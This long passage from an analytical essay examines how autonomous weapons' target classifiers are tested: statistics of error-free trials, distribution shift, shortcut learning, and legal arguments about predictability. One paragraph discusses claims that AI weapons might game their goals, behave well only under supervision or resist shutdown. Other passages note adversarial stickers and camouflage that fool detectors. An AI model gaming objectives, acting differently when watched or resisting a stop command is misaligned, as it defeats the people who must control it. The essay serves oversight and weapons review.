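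A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false positives for this system, even though the system never achieves both at once. The two figures can be meaningfully combined only if they were measured at the same threshold. Backstrom and Henderson add that the right threshold depends on whether a person independently checks each match before firing. If so, more false positives are acceptable than if the system fires by itself.

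The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) asks what it means for predictability and reliability if a self-driving car's software identifies something as "89% stop sign". The 89% can be read as the chance that the object is a stop sign only if the software's scores are calibrated. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9 for "tank" are tanks. Testers check this by grouping outputs with similar scores and counting how many in each group were correct.

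Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose testers find perfect calibration on a range where half the objects are tanks. A score of 0.9 there means the evidence favours "tank" by nine to one. If the weapon then flies over an area where one object in 100 is a tank, the starting odds are one to 99, and evidence of the same strength raises them only to nine to 99. The chance that the object is a tank is then about 8 per cent, though the screen or log still shows 0.9. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in war they would have to estimate it.

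The ICRC also asks whether such figures must reach 99.9 per cent, and how anyone could be certain that they had. Checking a figure that high takes many trials, and the number needed can be calculated.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that testers show a weapon *n* objects it should not attack and it matches none of them. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate, *p*, may be higher. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

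(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had more than 30 cases and had not yet seen a particular complication. The shortcut gives the following limits, which are illustrations rather than results for any weapon.

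| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports, at most, the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To support a claim of below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

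The limit for all 300 trials also does not apply to each test condition separately. If testers divide the trials evenly among desert, forest, town, snow, rain and darkness, each condition gets 50 trials and has a limit of about 5.8 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence that all six limits hold at once, each limit rises to about 9 per cent. Lowering the 5.8 per cent limits to 1 per cent would take about 1,800 trials in total. The division matters most when a commander plans to use the weapon in only one of these conditions, because the overall figure could then be seriously misleading.

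The trials also have to test for the kind of error in question. If a weapon finds 300 tanks out of 300, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 1 per cent. But this result puts no limit on how often the weapon would attack tractors, because the trials included no tractors.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose true error rate was at or above the limit would complete the test without an error at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit. Good systems also often fail the test. A system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Developers who expect this will want either a longer test that permits a few failures or other evidence to supplement the trials.

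### The same sum for self-driving cars

The same problem arises with self-driving cars, where failures are much rarer. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial, for which the formula above gives 275 million miles at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

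That calculation assumes that the cars kill nobody. If their death rate is about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent means driving the fleet until it has been involved in about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take some 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Rarer failures take more driving to measure, so a safer car takes longer to prove safe. Injuries are more common than deaths, and a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates.

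*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like those of Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, relies on the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a run without failures. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion miles, because Kalra and Paddock apply the Gaussian approximation there to about 96 deaths and use it only when there are more than 30.

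A more serious objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers knew before the cars went on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian inference to include that knowledge, starting with a degree of belief and revising it in light of the test results. Zhao and colleagues assume that the developers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars meet this goal needs only 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure. Zhao and colleagues choose the least favourable assumptions consistent with each starting belief, so the smaller figure doesn't depend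 on any optimism beyond that belief.

The same method would change the number of trials needed for a weapon. Suppose the designers aim at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent and the assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the actual rate is no more than 1 per cent. If the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the weapon meets the design goal, about 75 trials without a false positive would be enough, instead of 300, but with only 10 per cent confidence at the start, about 520 would be needed.

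The source of the 90 per cent therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. They note that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned parts correct in this way. A weapon might have a comparable safeguard that blocks firing outside a set area. Engineers could have good reason to trust it, but they could not infer from this how often the classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank inside the area. A strong prior belief that such errors are rare would need its own evidence, and an assessor who has none has little excuse for running fewer trials.

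Statisticians also warn against treating the upper limit as the best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the 3/*n* rule is pessimistic and that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. If three components of a weapon each pass 300 trials, adding their limits gives a failure rate of about 3 per cent, but all three are unlikely to be as bad as their limits allow. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. This is sound advice for a commander estimating expected civilian harm, but someone deciding whether the tests alone justify a promise of "below 1 per cent" still needs the upper limit.

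### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers know the right answer in each trial. Zhao and colleagues accept that the first three assumptions may fail even for cars, though they think the simple model is often a tolerable approximation. All four are harder to meet in weapon tests.

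Independent trials require many different vehicles, and a test team may have only thirty suitable ones and fly a drone over each of them ten times. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, the 300 passes provide only as much information as 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 9.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. In practice, the limit would fall between these figures because light and angle vary from pass to pass. Errors may also be linked in use. Every drone of one type may carry the same software, so if one of them mistakes a certain kind of covered trailer for a rocket launcher, the others probably will too. The chance of a disastrous number of errors in one day would then be higher than if errors occurred independently at the same average rate.

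The next assumption, that the trials resemble the conditions of use, is harder to satisfy. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, an email discussion of the RAND report, Thomas (2016) added to another engineer's estimate of the miles required the condition that the test cars encounter the "same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers used for comparison. Car developers can at least test in ordinary traffic, but weapon testers cannot sample the conditions of a war that has not begun.

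Tests of even a simple trigger can go wrong. Backstrom and Henderson discuss an anti-vehicle mine set to explode under a load of 150 kg, so that a person stepping on it should be safe. They quote biomechanical research which found that a nine-year-old girl weighing 40 kg exerts a force of 167 kg when she runs barefoot downhill, and that a running man exerts 213 kg. If testers placed people's standing weight on the mine a thousand times, they would have a perfect record and an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. Because those trials left out running, they would not reveal that the mine, working exactly as specified, would kill the girl.

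*New capabilities in warfare* cites a 2008 finding on recognition software by a joint task force of two US advisory bodies, the Defense Science Board and the Intelligence Science Board. The task force found that such systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data, and explained that developers had measured performance on unrealistically controlled data. That explanation still matters, although the finding is too old to describe today's classifiers.

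The ICRC points out more broadly that testers can't try every possible input to an autonomous system, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tried. Backstrom and Henderson quote the US Air Force making a similar point. Testers can still estimate reliability from a sample, just as an opinion poll can be accurate when pollsters question a tiny fraction of voters, drawn at random from the right population. However many images are possible, 3,000 clean trials limit the failure rate to 0.1 per cent, so long as the trials are a random sample of what the weapon will meet. Such a sample is hard to get, especially when an enemy chooses part of what the weapon meets. The ICRC mentions experiments in which researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign. An opponent in war would constantly look for such tricks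 and use the ones that worked. The failure rate from the tests would then no longer describe the weapon's performance, which is a particular form of distribution shift.

When developers fix the software after a failure, their earlier trials no longer represent the current version. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a test car caused a death, the redesign that followed could make the existing data on deaths obsolete. Developers who start again after every failure and report only the last, error-free run also overstate what it proves. If a system has a true error rate of 1 per cent and none of the fixes makes any difference, each run of 300 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of being error-free. Over ten versions, with one run each, the chance of at least one error-free run is about 40 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many runs came before the successful one.

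Software may also change after its final test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. Their subject is AI agents that use tools, keep a memory and help staffs to plan, rather than target classifiers, and they expect such agents to weaken all eight assumptions. An agent that accumulates memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't have this problem by itself. But if such an agent chose which sensor images to send to the classifier, it could change the mix of objects the classifier receives, and therefore the classifier's precision, even though the classifier's software stayed the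 same.

Finally, testers have to know what each object really was. This is fairly easy on a range, where they placed the objects themselves, but with recordings from real operations they depend on analysts' labels. If 1 per cent of the labels on 3,000 harmless objects are wrong, even a flawless system will appear to make about 30 errors, and the test can't confirm an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Errors are more dangerous when the analyst and the system make the same one, because the test counts it as a success. For example, both might mistake a farm vehicle for a launcher in a blurred image.

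### Reliability figures in a weapon review

Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers who review weapons to understand this kind of evidence. They define reliability as the probability that a system functions correctly over a specified life, at a given level of confidence, and they stress that no single pass-or-fail test can establish it. Each level of confidence requires a minimum number of tests. If the budget can't cover that many, they think it naive to run fewer and assume that the result will still be of some use, because it may mislead.

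This is slightly too strict, because fifty clean trials do provide information. They limit the failure rate to 5.8 per cent, and they mislead only when someone reports them as meeting the original requirement. Backstrom and Henderson's practical recommendation still holds. The required confidence should depend on the consequences of a failure, so a tracer round can have a low standard, while the target recognition of an autonomous weapon may need a very high one. If a state can't afford the tests needed for civilian safety, it should restrict the weapon's approved uses until field experience provides the missing evidence.

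They suggest gathering that experience by deploying the system first in a semi-autonomous mode, with a person approving each release, and analysing the data after every mission. This could produce far more realistic trials than a range, but what the trials can show depends on what the system records. If it stores only the attacks that the operator approved, the analysts will never see the false positives that the operator caught. If it stores only its matches, they can't calculate how many targets it missed or how many harmless objects it correctly ignored. The operator's approval doesn't prove that the target was real either, as the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado shows.

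Backstrom and Henderson also want lawyers to take part before the tests begin, by turning legal concerns into requirements that engineers can measure. "The weapon must distinguish ambulances from troop carriers" is too vague to test. A testable version, invented here as an illustration, would require the weapon to identify fewer than one in 1,000 armoured ambulances as targets, with 95 per cent confidence, at the threshold it will use in the field and in the terrain and weather for which the state approves it. The engineers could then say at once that showing this would take about 3,000 independent trials with ambulances and no errors. They may well add that they can't run that many, and the lawyer would then know this before anyone buys the weapon.

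When a state buys a weapon from abroad, the manufacturer may refuse to disclose enough about its encrypted proprietary software for the state to judge how reliable the software is. Backstrom and Henderson cite another 2008 report, by the Defense Science Board alone, which found that even the US government had limited access to its contractors' test data. They also observe that the details of a weapon's capabilities are often highly classified, and that even the lawyers, engineers and operators reviewing it may each have access to only some of them.

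Public statements about military AI may promise testing without giving a reliability figure. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will search intelligence data and offer options to commanders. Richard and colleagues report that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", a description that could fit 50 trials or 50,000. They propose defining the conditions under which evidence about such systems expires and naming an owner for any remaining uncertainty. For a target classifier, the evidence could expire when the system gets a new software version or sensor, or moves to a theatre where it was never flown in testing.

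## Predictability in conditions the tests did not cover

When a weapon is used in a theatre where nobody has tested it, the failure rate from its tests may no longer hold, and its user has to anticipate how it will behave. Predictability is how well a given person can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances, including its errors. It depends partly on what that person knows. An engineer who has studied the test results may foresee an error that would surprise the officer who launches the weapon.

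### Errors that a user can foresee

Suppose a classifier labels every covered trailer as a rocket launcher but makes no other mistakes. If one in ten harmless vehicles in the area is a covered trailer, the classifier's false-positive rate is 10 per cent. A commander who knows about the fault can foresee every error and keep the weapon away from roads that trailers use. A second classifier wrongly matches only one harmless vehicle in 1,000, but nobody has found anything that the misidentified vehicles have in common. It is far more reliable, yet the commander can't avoid its errors by choosing another road. The best forecast for any single harmless vehicle is a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match.

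Errors without a pattern can still be predictable in number. If the second classifier's errors are independent and it examines 10,000 harmless vehicles, the commander can expect about ten false matches, and the actual number will be between 4 and 17 about 97 per cent of the time. The first classifier's individual errors can be predicted, but only by someone who knows where the trailers are. The first could therefore be the safer weapon if the area is under good surveillance, but the second would almost certainly be safer if it is not.

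Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, noted that engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability, and called for a definition of predictability as well. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates the two terms because a failure can itself be predictable. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes narrow predictability, where the user knows how the system carries out its task, from broad predictability, where the user knows what will result from activating it. The commander with the first classifier has narrow predictability, but must find out what is on the road to have broad predictability.

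Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates how testing helps soldiers anticipate errors. If tests reveal that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack.

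### A matter of degree

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability together with understandability, so that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Either is possible without the other. For example, someone who has watched a classifier sort thousands of images may predict its output well without knowing how it works.

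*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarises the study, states that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on how well people can understand the system and on its surroundings, and both become harder to achieve as the system and its surroundings grow more complex. The ICRC lists similar factors: the environment, how the system interacts with it, and the complexity of the task. The same drone may be fairly predictable to an experienced crew over a desert and much less so to a new crew over a town.

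*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* reports that Holland Michel's study also recommends standardised metrics to grade predictability. This is compatible with the finding that nobody can measure predictability universally if testers specify the users and conditions for each grade. For instance, they could ask operators before each trial whether the system will match the object, and count how often the operators are right.

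Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also place weapons on a spectrum, with mechanical systems that have little ability to adapt at one end and systems that no armed force would want to use at the other. They doubt that either end is realistic. They point out that hardware and software limit what even an unpredictable system can do. A drone with one warhead and fuel for forty minutes cannot strike twice or hit anything out of range, whatever its classifier does.

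### When the surroundings change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. The test images then come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images, so the score measures how well the model handles images like those it was trained on. UNIDIR (2021), summarising a report by Holland Michel, warned that people cannot always expect autonomous systems to perform in use as they did in testing.

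Part of this problem is simple arithmetic. The overall error rate is an average of the rates in each kind of surroundings, weighted by how often the weapon meets them:

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Suppose a classifier errs on 1 per cent of objects in open country and 5 per cent in towns. If 80 per cent of the objects are in open country and the rest are in towns, the overall error rate is 1.8 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, it is 4.2 per cent. A planner who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate without further tests. But suppose a fifth of the objects are in snow, which no test included, and the error rate elsewhere is 1 per cent. The overall rate could then be anything from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent, and more trials without snow would not narrow that range much.

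Experiments show how large the change can be. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO used three collections of images to train a detector to find vehicles in infrared images from drones. The detector scored a mean average precision of 63.3 out of 100 on images from the same collections that were not used in training. The score is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and locates each vehicle more accurately.

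Eker and colleagues then tried two other collections. The Kust4K images have a similar viewpoint to the training images, but the drones in VTUAV flew at only 5 to 20 metres, much lower than most of the other drones. They also tested whether adding images from each new collection to the training data would help.

| Images added to the training data | Score on Kust4K | Score on VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
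| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Ordinary photographs from the new collection, turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Infrared images that one AI method made from the photographs | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Infrared images that another AI method made from them | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real infrared images from the new collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Unfamiliarity explains only part of the fall from 63.3 to 25.6 on VTUAV, because a new collection may also be harder. Even with real local images in its training data, the detector reached only 52.3, so roughly 11 of the 38 lost points reflect harder images and 27 reflect unfamiliarity. On Kust4K the score fell by 12.5 points, but the loss from unfamiliarity was larger, at 16.7 points, because the detector did better there than on its original collections once it had trained on local images. The grey photographs recovered about half of that loss even though they contain no heat information,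 so much of the difficulty lay in the size of the vehicles, the viewpoint and the background.

Detectors can also perform worse in a new region. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), whose group includes the US Army Research Laboratory, used AI-generated images to prepare detectors for new areas and published new test data from New Zealand and Utah. Their method raised detection scores by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original area alone. This gain is only an indirect measure of the performance lost in a new region, because the method may not have recovered all of it.

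The figures for weather are less informative. *LiG-DETR* (2026) tests aerial detectors in sunshine, dusk, fog, darkness and rain that their training did not cover. Its own detector averages 29.1 per cent, against 24.1 for an established one, but without a score in familiar weather, these figures don't show how much performance drops. An average over five conditions may also hide a failure in one of them. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) isolates the effect of weather by simulating six kinds in otherwise similar aerial scenes. Real datasets seldom let researchers isolate one condition in this way. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that a leading dataset is concentrated in particular places and periods, so a change of region may also be a change of date or camera.

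*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports often-quoted performance losses of 30 and 50 per cent when two detectors built for ground-level photographs had to find people from the air, but both detectors date from the 2010s. Newer designs haven't removed the problem. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models that search for whatever object a user names. They did reasonably well on a tidy collection of aerial pictures but much worse on crowded satellite images with objects of very different sizes.

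### Right answers from the wrong part of the image

A model trained to recognise vehicles may learn to recognise the ground they stand on. Training rewards any feature that separates the classes, so if each type of vehicle appeared on a slightly different patch of grass, the model may classify the vehicles by the grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Such a model can score very well when the test images have the same backgrounds, then misidentify the same vehicles on different ground.

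In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined how much recognition depends on the vehicle itself in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be made day or night and in any weather. He used two public collections: MSTAR, with ten types of military vehicle, and ATRNet-STAR, with forty types of civilian vehicle. For each test, he trained one network on whole images, another on images with the square containing the vehicle blacked out, and a third on the square alone.

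| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network shown only backgrounds could thus identify the vehicle correctly nearly three times in four on MSTAR. This shows that the background contains enough information to do so, but not that a network given the whole image uses it. The last row is better evidence that it does. Shaya trained these networks on sandstone and bare soil and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. With whole images, accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent in the training scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the errors there.

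It is unclear whether the shortcut explains the rest of the fall in accuracy. A network that saw only a square around the vehicle still got more than two-thirds of its answers wrong, but the squares measured 80 pixels across and a typical vehicle occupied a box of about 45 by 45, so roughly two-thirds of each square was still ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection, suggests that accuracy may also fall because clutter such as trees can alter the radar features of the vehicle itself.

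Shaya also varied the depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the radar points, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. At angles missing from a network's training, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. This loss is partly predictable, because a radar's operator knows its angle and can compare it with the training data. The prediction is rough, though, because individual results for a 15-degree gap ranged from 37 to 73 per cent.

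In a further experiment, Shaya trained networks on thirty vehicle types at two angles and on another ten at only the first, then tested them on all forty at the second. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised those ten types only 9 per cent of the time. They did better, at 22.4 per cent, when no type had training images at the second angle. Apparently, the networks trained on thirty types at the second angle had learned to classify anything seen from that angle as one of those thirty.

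In about 98 per cent of the errors, the vehicle was misidentified as one of those thirty types. The networks had no "unknown" output, and their accuracy on the thirty types, 68.6 per cent, was high enough for them to appear competent at that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident identifications, but he reports only the type each network selected, not its score, so a confidence threshold might have stopped some of them. In a weapon, such an error would be most dangerous if the incompletely covered vehicle were an ambulance and the type it resembled were a target.

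### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score and behave differently in conditions the test did not cover. If every tank in a set of test images stands on mud and every lorry on tarmac, a model that identifies tanks by their turrets and a model that identifies them by the mud will get the same score. They will classify a tank on a road differently, but more test images from the same place would not reveal which model relies on the mud.

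Shaya found something similar when he compared his usual network, first trained on photographs, with SARATR-X, first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR. With the vehicles removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3, so the radar model was better at using the background. When he trained both on the two simple ATRNet-STAR scenes and tested them on the new ones, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and the other network 22.8. The results published with ATRNet-STAR rank the two in the opposite order, so even the ranking depends on details of training.

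Eker and colleagues found a larger divergence. On the original three collections, every detector in the comparison scored between 62.9 and 63.8, whatever images they had added to its training data. On VTUAV, the same training choices produced scores from 21.1 to 52.3. A buyer who saw only the first set of results would have had almost no basis for choosing between the detectors. This also means that a new version of a weapon's software can match the old version's score but make different errors, which is one reason to retest after updates.

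### Enemies, learning and swarms

The changes described so far are not meant to mislead the weapon, but an enemy can deliberately create whichever conditions suit it. Suppose a detector misses 90 per cent of vehicles in a condition that makes up 2 per cent of the tests. That condition adds only 1.8 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the enemy finds out and puts all its vehicles in that condition, the miss rate becomes 90 per cent.

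Camouflage is a familiar example of a condition that tests may not cover. Infrared detectors find vehicles by the contrast between their heat and that of their surroundings, and *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that special coatings and heat management can weaken that contrast. A user can at least foresee that an enemy will try such measures.

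Learning after activation also makes a weapon harder to predict. A model whose internal numbers are fixed gives the same output each time it receives exactly the same image, so engineers can reproduce an error by running the image again. Its errors seem random only because people don't know which images it will receive and have no simple description of those it gets wrong. If the model adjusts itself during a mission, its output also depends on all the inputs it has received since launch. Ten encounters, each with one of three kinds of object, can occur in 59,049 different sequences, and the model might end up slightly different after each sequence. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such adaptation may improve performance, but they count it among the features that make a weapon less predictable.

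Interacting systems can fail even if each passed its own tests. Suppose two drones share what they detect, and each raises its score for an object that the other has reported. One gives a lorry a score of 0.7 for "launcher" and reports it. The other raises its own score and reports back. After a few exchanges, both may exceed a threshold of 0.85 that neither would have reached alone. Spazian and colleagues call these hidden interactions and think they may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. They add that backup measures can make the problem worse by increasing complexity. The number of pairs that might interact also grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

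### Is an unpredictable weapon fired blindly?

The ICRC applies the ban on indiscriminate weapons to unpredictable ones. It reasons that users cannot direct a weapon at a military objective, or limit its effects, unless they can anticipate what it will do. If a weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing" and the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The argument applies whether the weapon is opaque to the lawyers who review it, the soldiers who use it, or both.

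People can know the probabilities of outcomes even when they cannot predict a single outcome. No gunner can say exactly where the next shell will land. But suppose that half of a gun's shells fall within 50 metres of the point of aim, and that they scatter evenly in all directions, following a bell curve. The share that falls within *r* metres is then 1 − 0.5^((*r*/50)²), which gives about 94 per cent within 100 metres and 99.8 per cent within 150. A commander can use these figures to decide whether a school is too close, so the gun is not being fired blindly. Blanchard and colleagues similarly want to quantify the unpredictability of autonomous weapons and weigh it with other risks.

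The ICRC grants that predictions about complex swarms would have to rest on probability distributions tied to the expected surroundings, but finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. Reliance on a probability distribution does not by itself justify this doubt, because artillery commanders rely on one too. Whether a commander can anticipate the effects depends on whether anyone knows the distribution in the place where the weapon will be used.

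Test results for a gun usually hold in a new country, because the scatter of shells depends on the barrel, the charge and the weather, which gunners can measure or correct for. Learned recognition has no comparable guarantee. Shaya's network was 96.8 per cent accurate in its training scenes, but a commander who relied on that figure in a factory district would have had a precise probability that was far from correct. The reply to the ICRC therefore holds within the tested conditions but is much weaker outside them. Blanchard and colleagues' own framework allows for this, since it includes an assessment of the quality of the information behind each probability. The ICRC's case is strongest for weapons that learn after activation, because the model in use is then different from the one that was tested.

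A stray shell usually lands near the point of aim, whereas a classifier's mistake can send a munition to a bus at the far edge of the search area. The user can still limit harm to civilians without understanding the classifier by choosing a search area such as a stretch of sea with no civilian ships or aircraft. Blanchard and colleagues similarly suggest that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if its impact is negligible. Whether a weapon is banned as indiscriminate depends on its normal or expected uses, so an opaque weapon intended only for such waters could fall outside the ban, while the same weapon intended for towns might not.

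The ICRC's wording leaves open whether a weapon must fail on all three counts. If the lack of an explanation were enough, the wording would also cover a classifier whose error rates in the conditions of use are well known to testers. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) leans that way, arguing that opaque systems are necessarily somewhat unpredictable because users can never have complete confidence in them, though this is also true of artillery shells.

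In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are sufficient if a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The networks that recognised vehicles by the ground beneath them did reach right answers for the wrong reason. Testers can expose such a fault without an explanation of the system's answers by trying it on new ground, but they have to think of doing so. Understanding a system helps people predict its behaviour, because someone who knows that a model relies on the background can foresee that new ground will cause trouble. Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where errors would do more harm.

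### Claims about technical risks

The evidence behind recent warnings about autonomous weapons varies greatly in quality. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists nine risks, including degradation, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions become less like its training data. The infrared and radar experiments directly support this risk, although they tested research models, not fielded weapons.

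The evidence is much weaker for several other risks that Colijn and Podar describe, including weapons that exploit loopholes in their goals, behave well only under supervision or resist being switched off. They illustrate these risks with invented scenarios, such as a system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and attacks building sites and fireworks, and they cite general research on AI safety. A classifier that only scores images cannot resist a stop command. An AI agent that planned and ran a mission might be able to, so armed forces that want to use such agents would need to test them for this. In target recognition, the closest behaviour to exploiting loopholes that researchers have measured is shortcut learning, in which a network meets its training objective by using the image background.

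They go too far when they also conclude that people cannot control or measure what they do not understand. Testers can measure how often an opaque classifier errs in given conditions, even if they don't know why it errs.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. It describes a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and one validated only in temperate Europe that may do worse in the tropics. These are example scenarios, but the falls in performance in the radar and infrared experiments make them credible. The paper's list of existing weapons, which includes Russia's Lancet loitering munition, is evidence of how widely armed forces are adopting AI, but not of how accurately any of those weapons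 recognises a target.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that tuning a system for one setting may harm its performance in others. Eker and colleagues found almost no such harm. Adding images from a new collection never lowered the score on the old ones by more than 0.4 points, but they kept the old images in the training data. Developers rushing to tune a weapon for a single front might not do so.

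Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR published his later report. The evidence supports "inevitable" for learned recognition used well beyond its tested conditions, but it only partly supports "unforeseeable". Anyone who knew the radar's angle could have predicted that Shaya's networks would misidentify more vehicles, though not exactly which ones.

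Public research cannot show how much accuracy a fielded weapon loses in new terrain. *YOLOatr* (2025) attributes the shortage of labelled infrared images of military objects to confidentiality, and most of the vehicles in the recent experiments are civilian. The MSTAR dataset contains military vehicles, but it dates from the 1990s. A network can also score 73 per cent on it even when the vehicles are hidden from it.

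## How a targeting system is validated from design to combat use

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification suits the intended use. A network that recognises vehicles by the ground beneath them can still pass verification, for example by reaching 99 per cent accuracy on an agreed set of images when the contract calls for 95. The Patriot software that classified a British Tornado as a missile applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad for Kuwait in 2003. Verification would not have found this fault, but validation for that theatre might have.

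Learned recognition also makes verification harder. In conventional software, engineers can trace each system requirement through more detailed requirements to particular lines of code, and back again. According to the British Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), machine learning often breaks this chain at the most detailed level. No line of code in a trained classifier corresponds to a requirement such as "must not match armoured ambulances". The policy therefore requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent behind the system's requirements. The data in effect become part of the specification, so verification has to start with them.

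### Data, simulators and field trials

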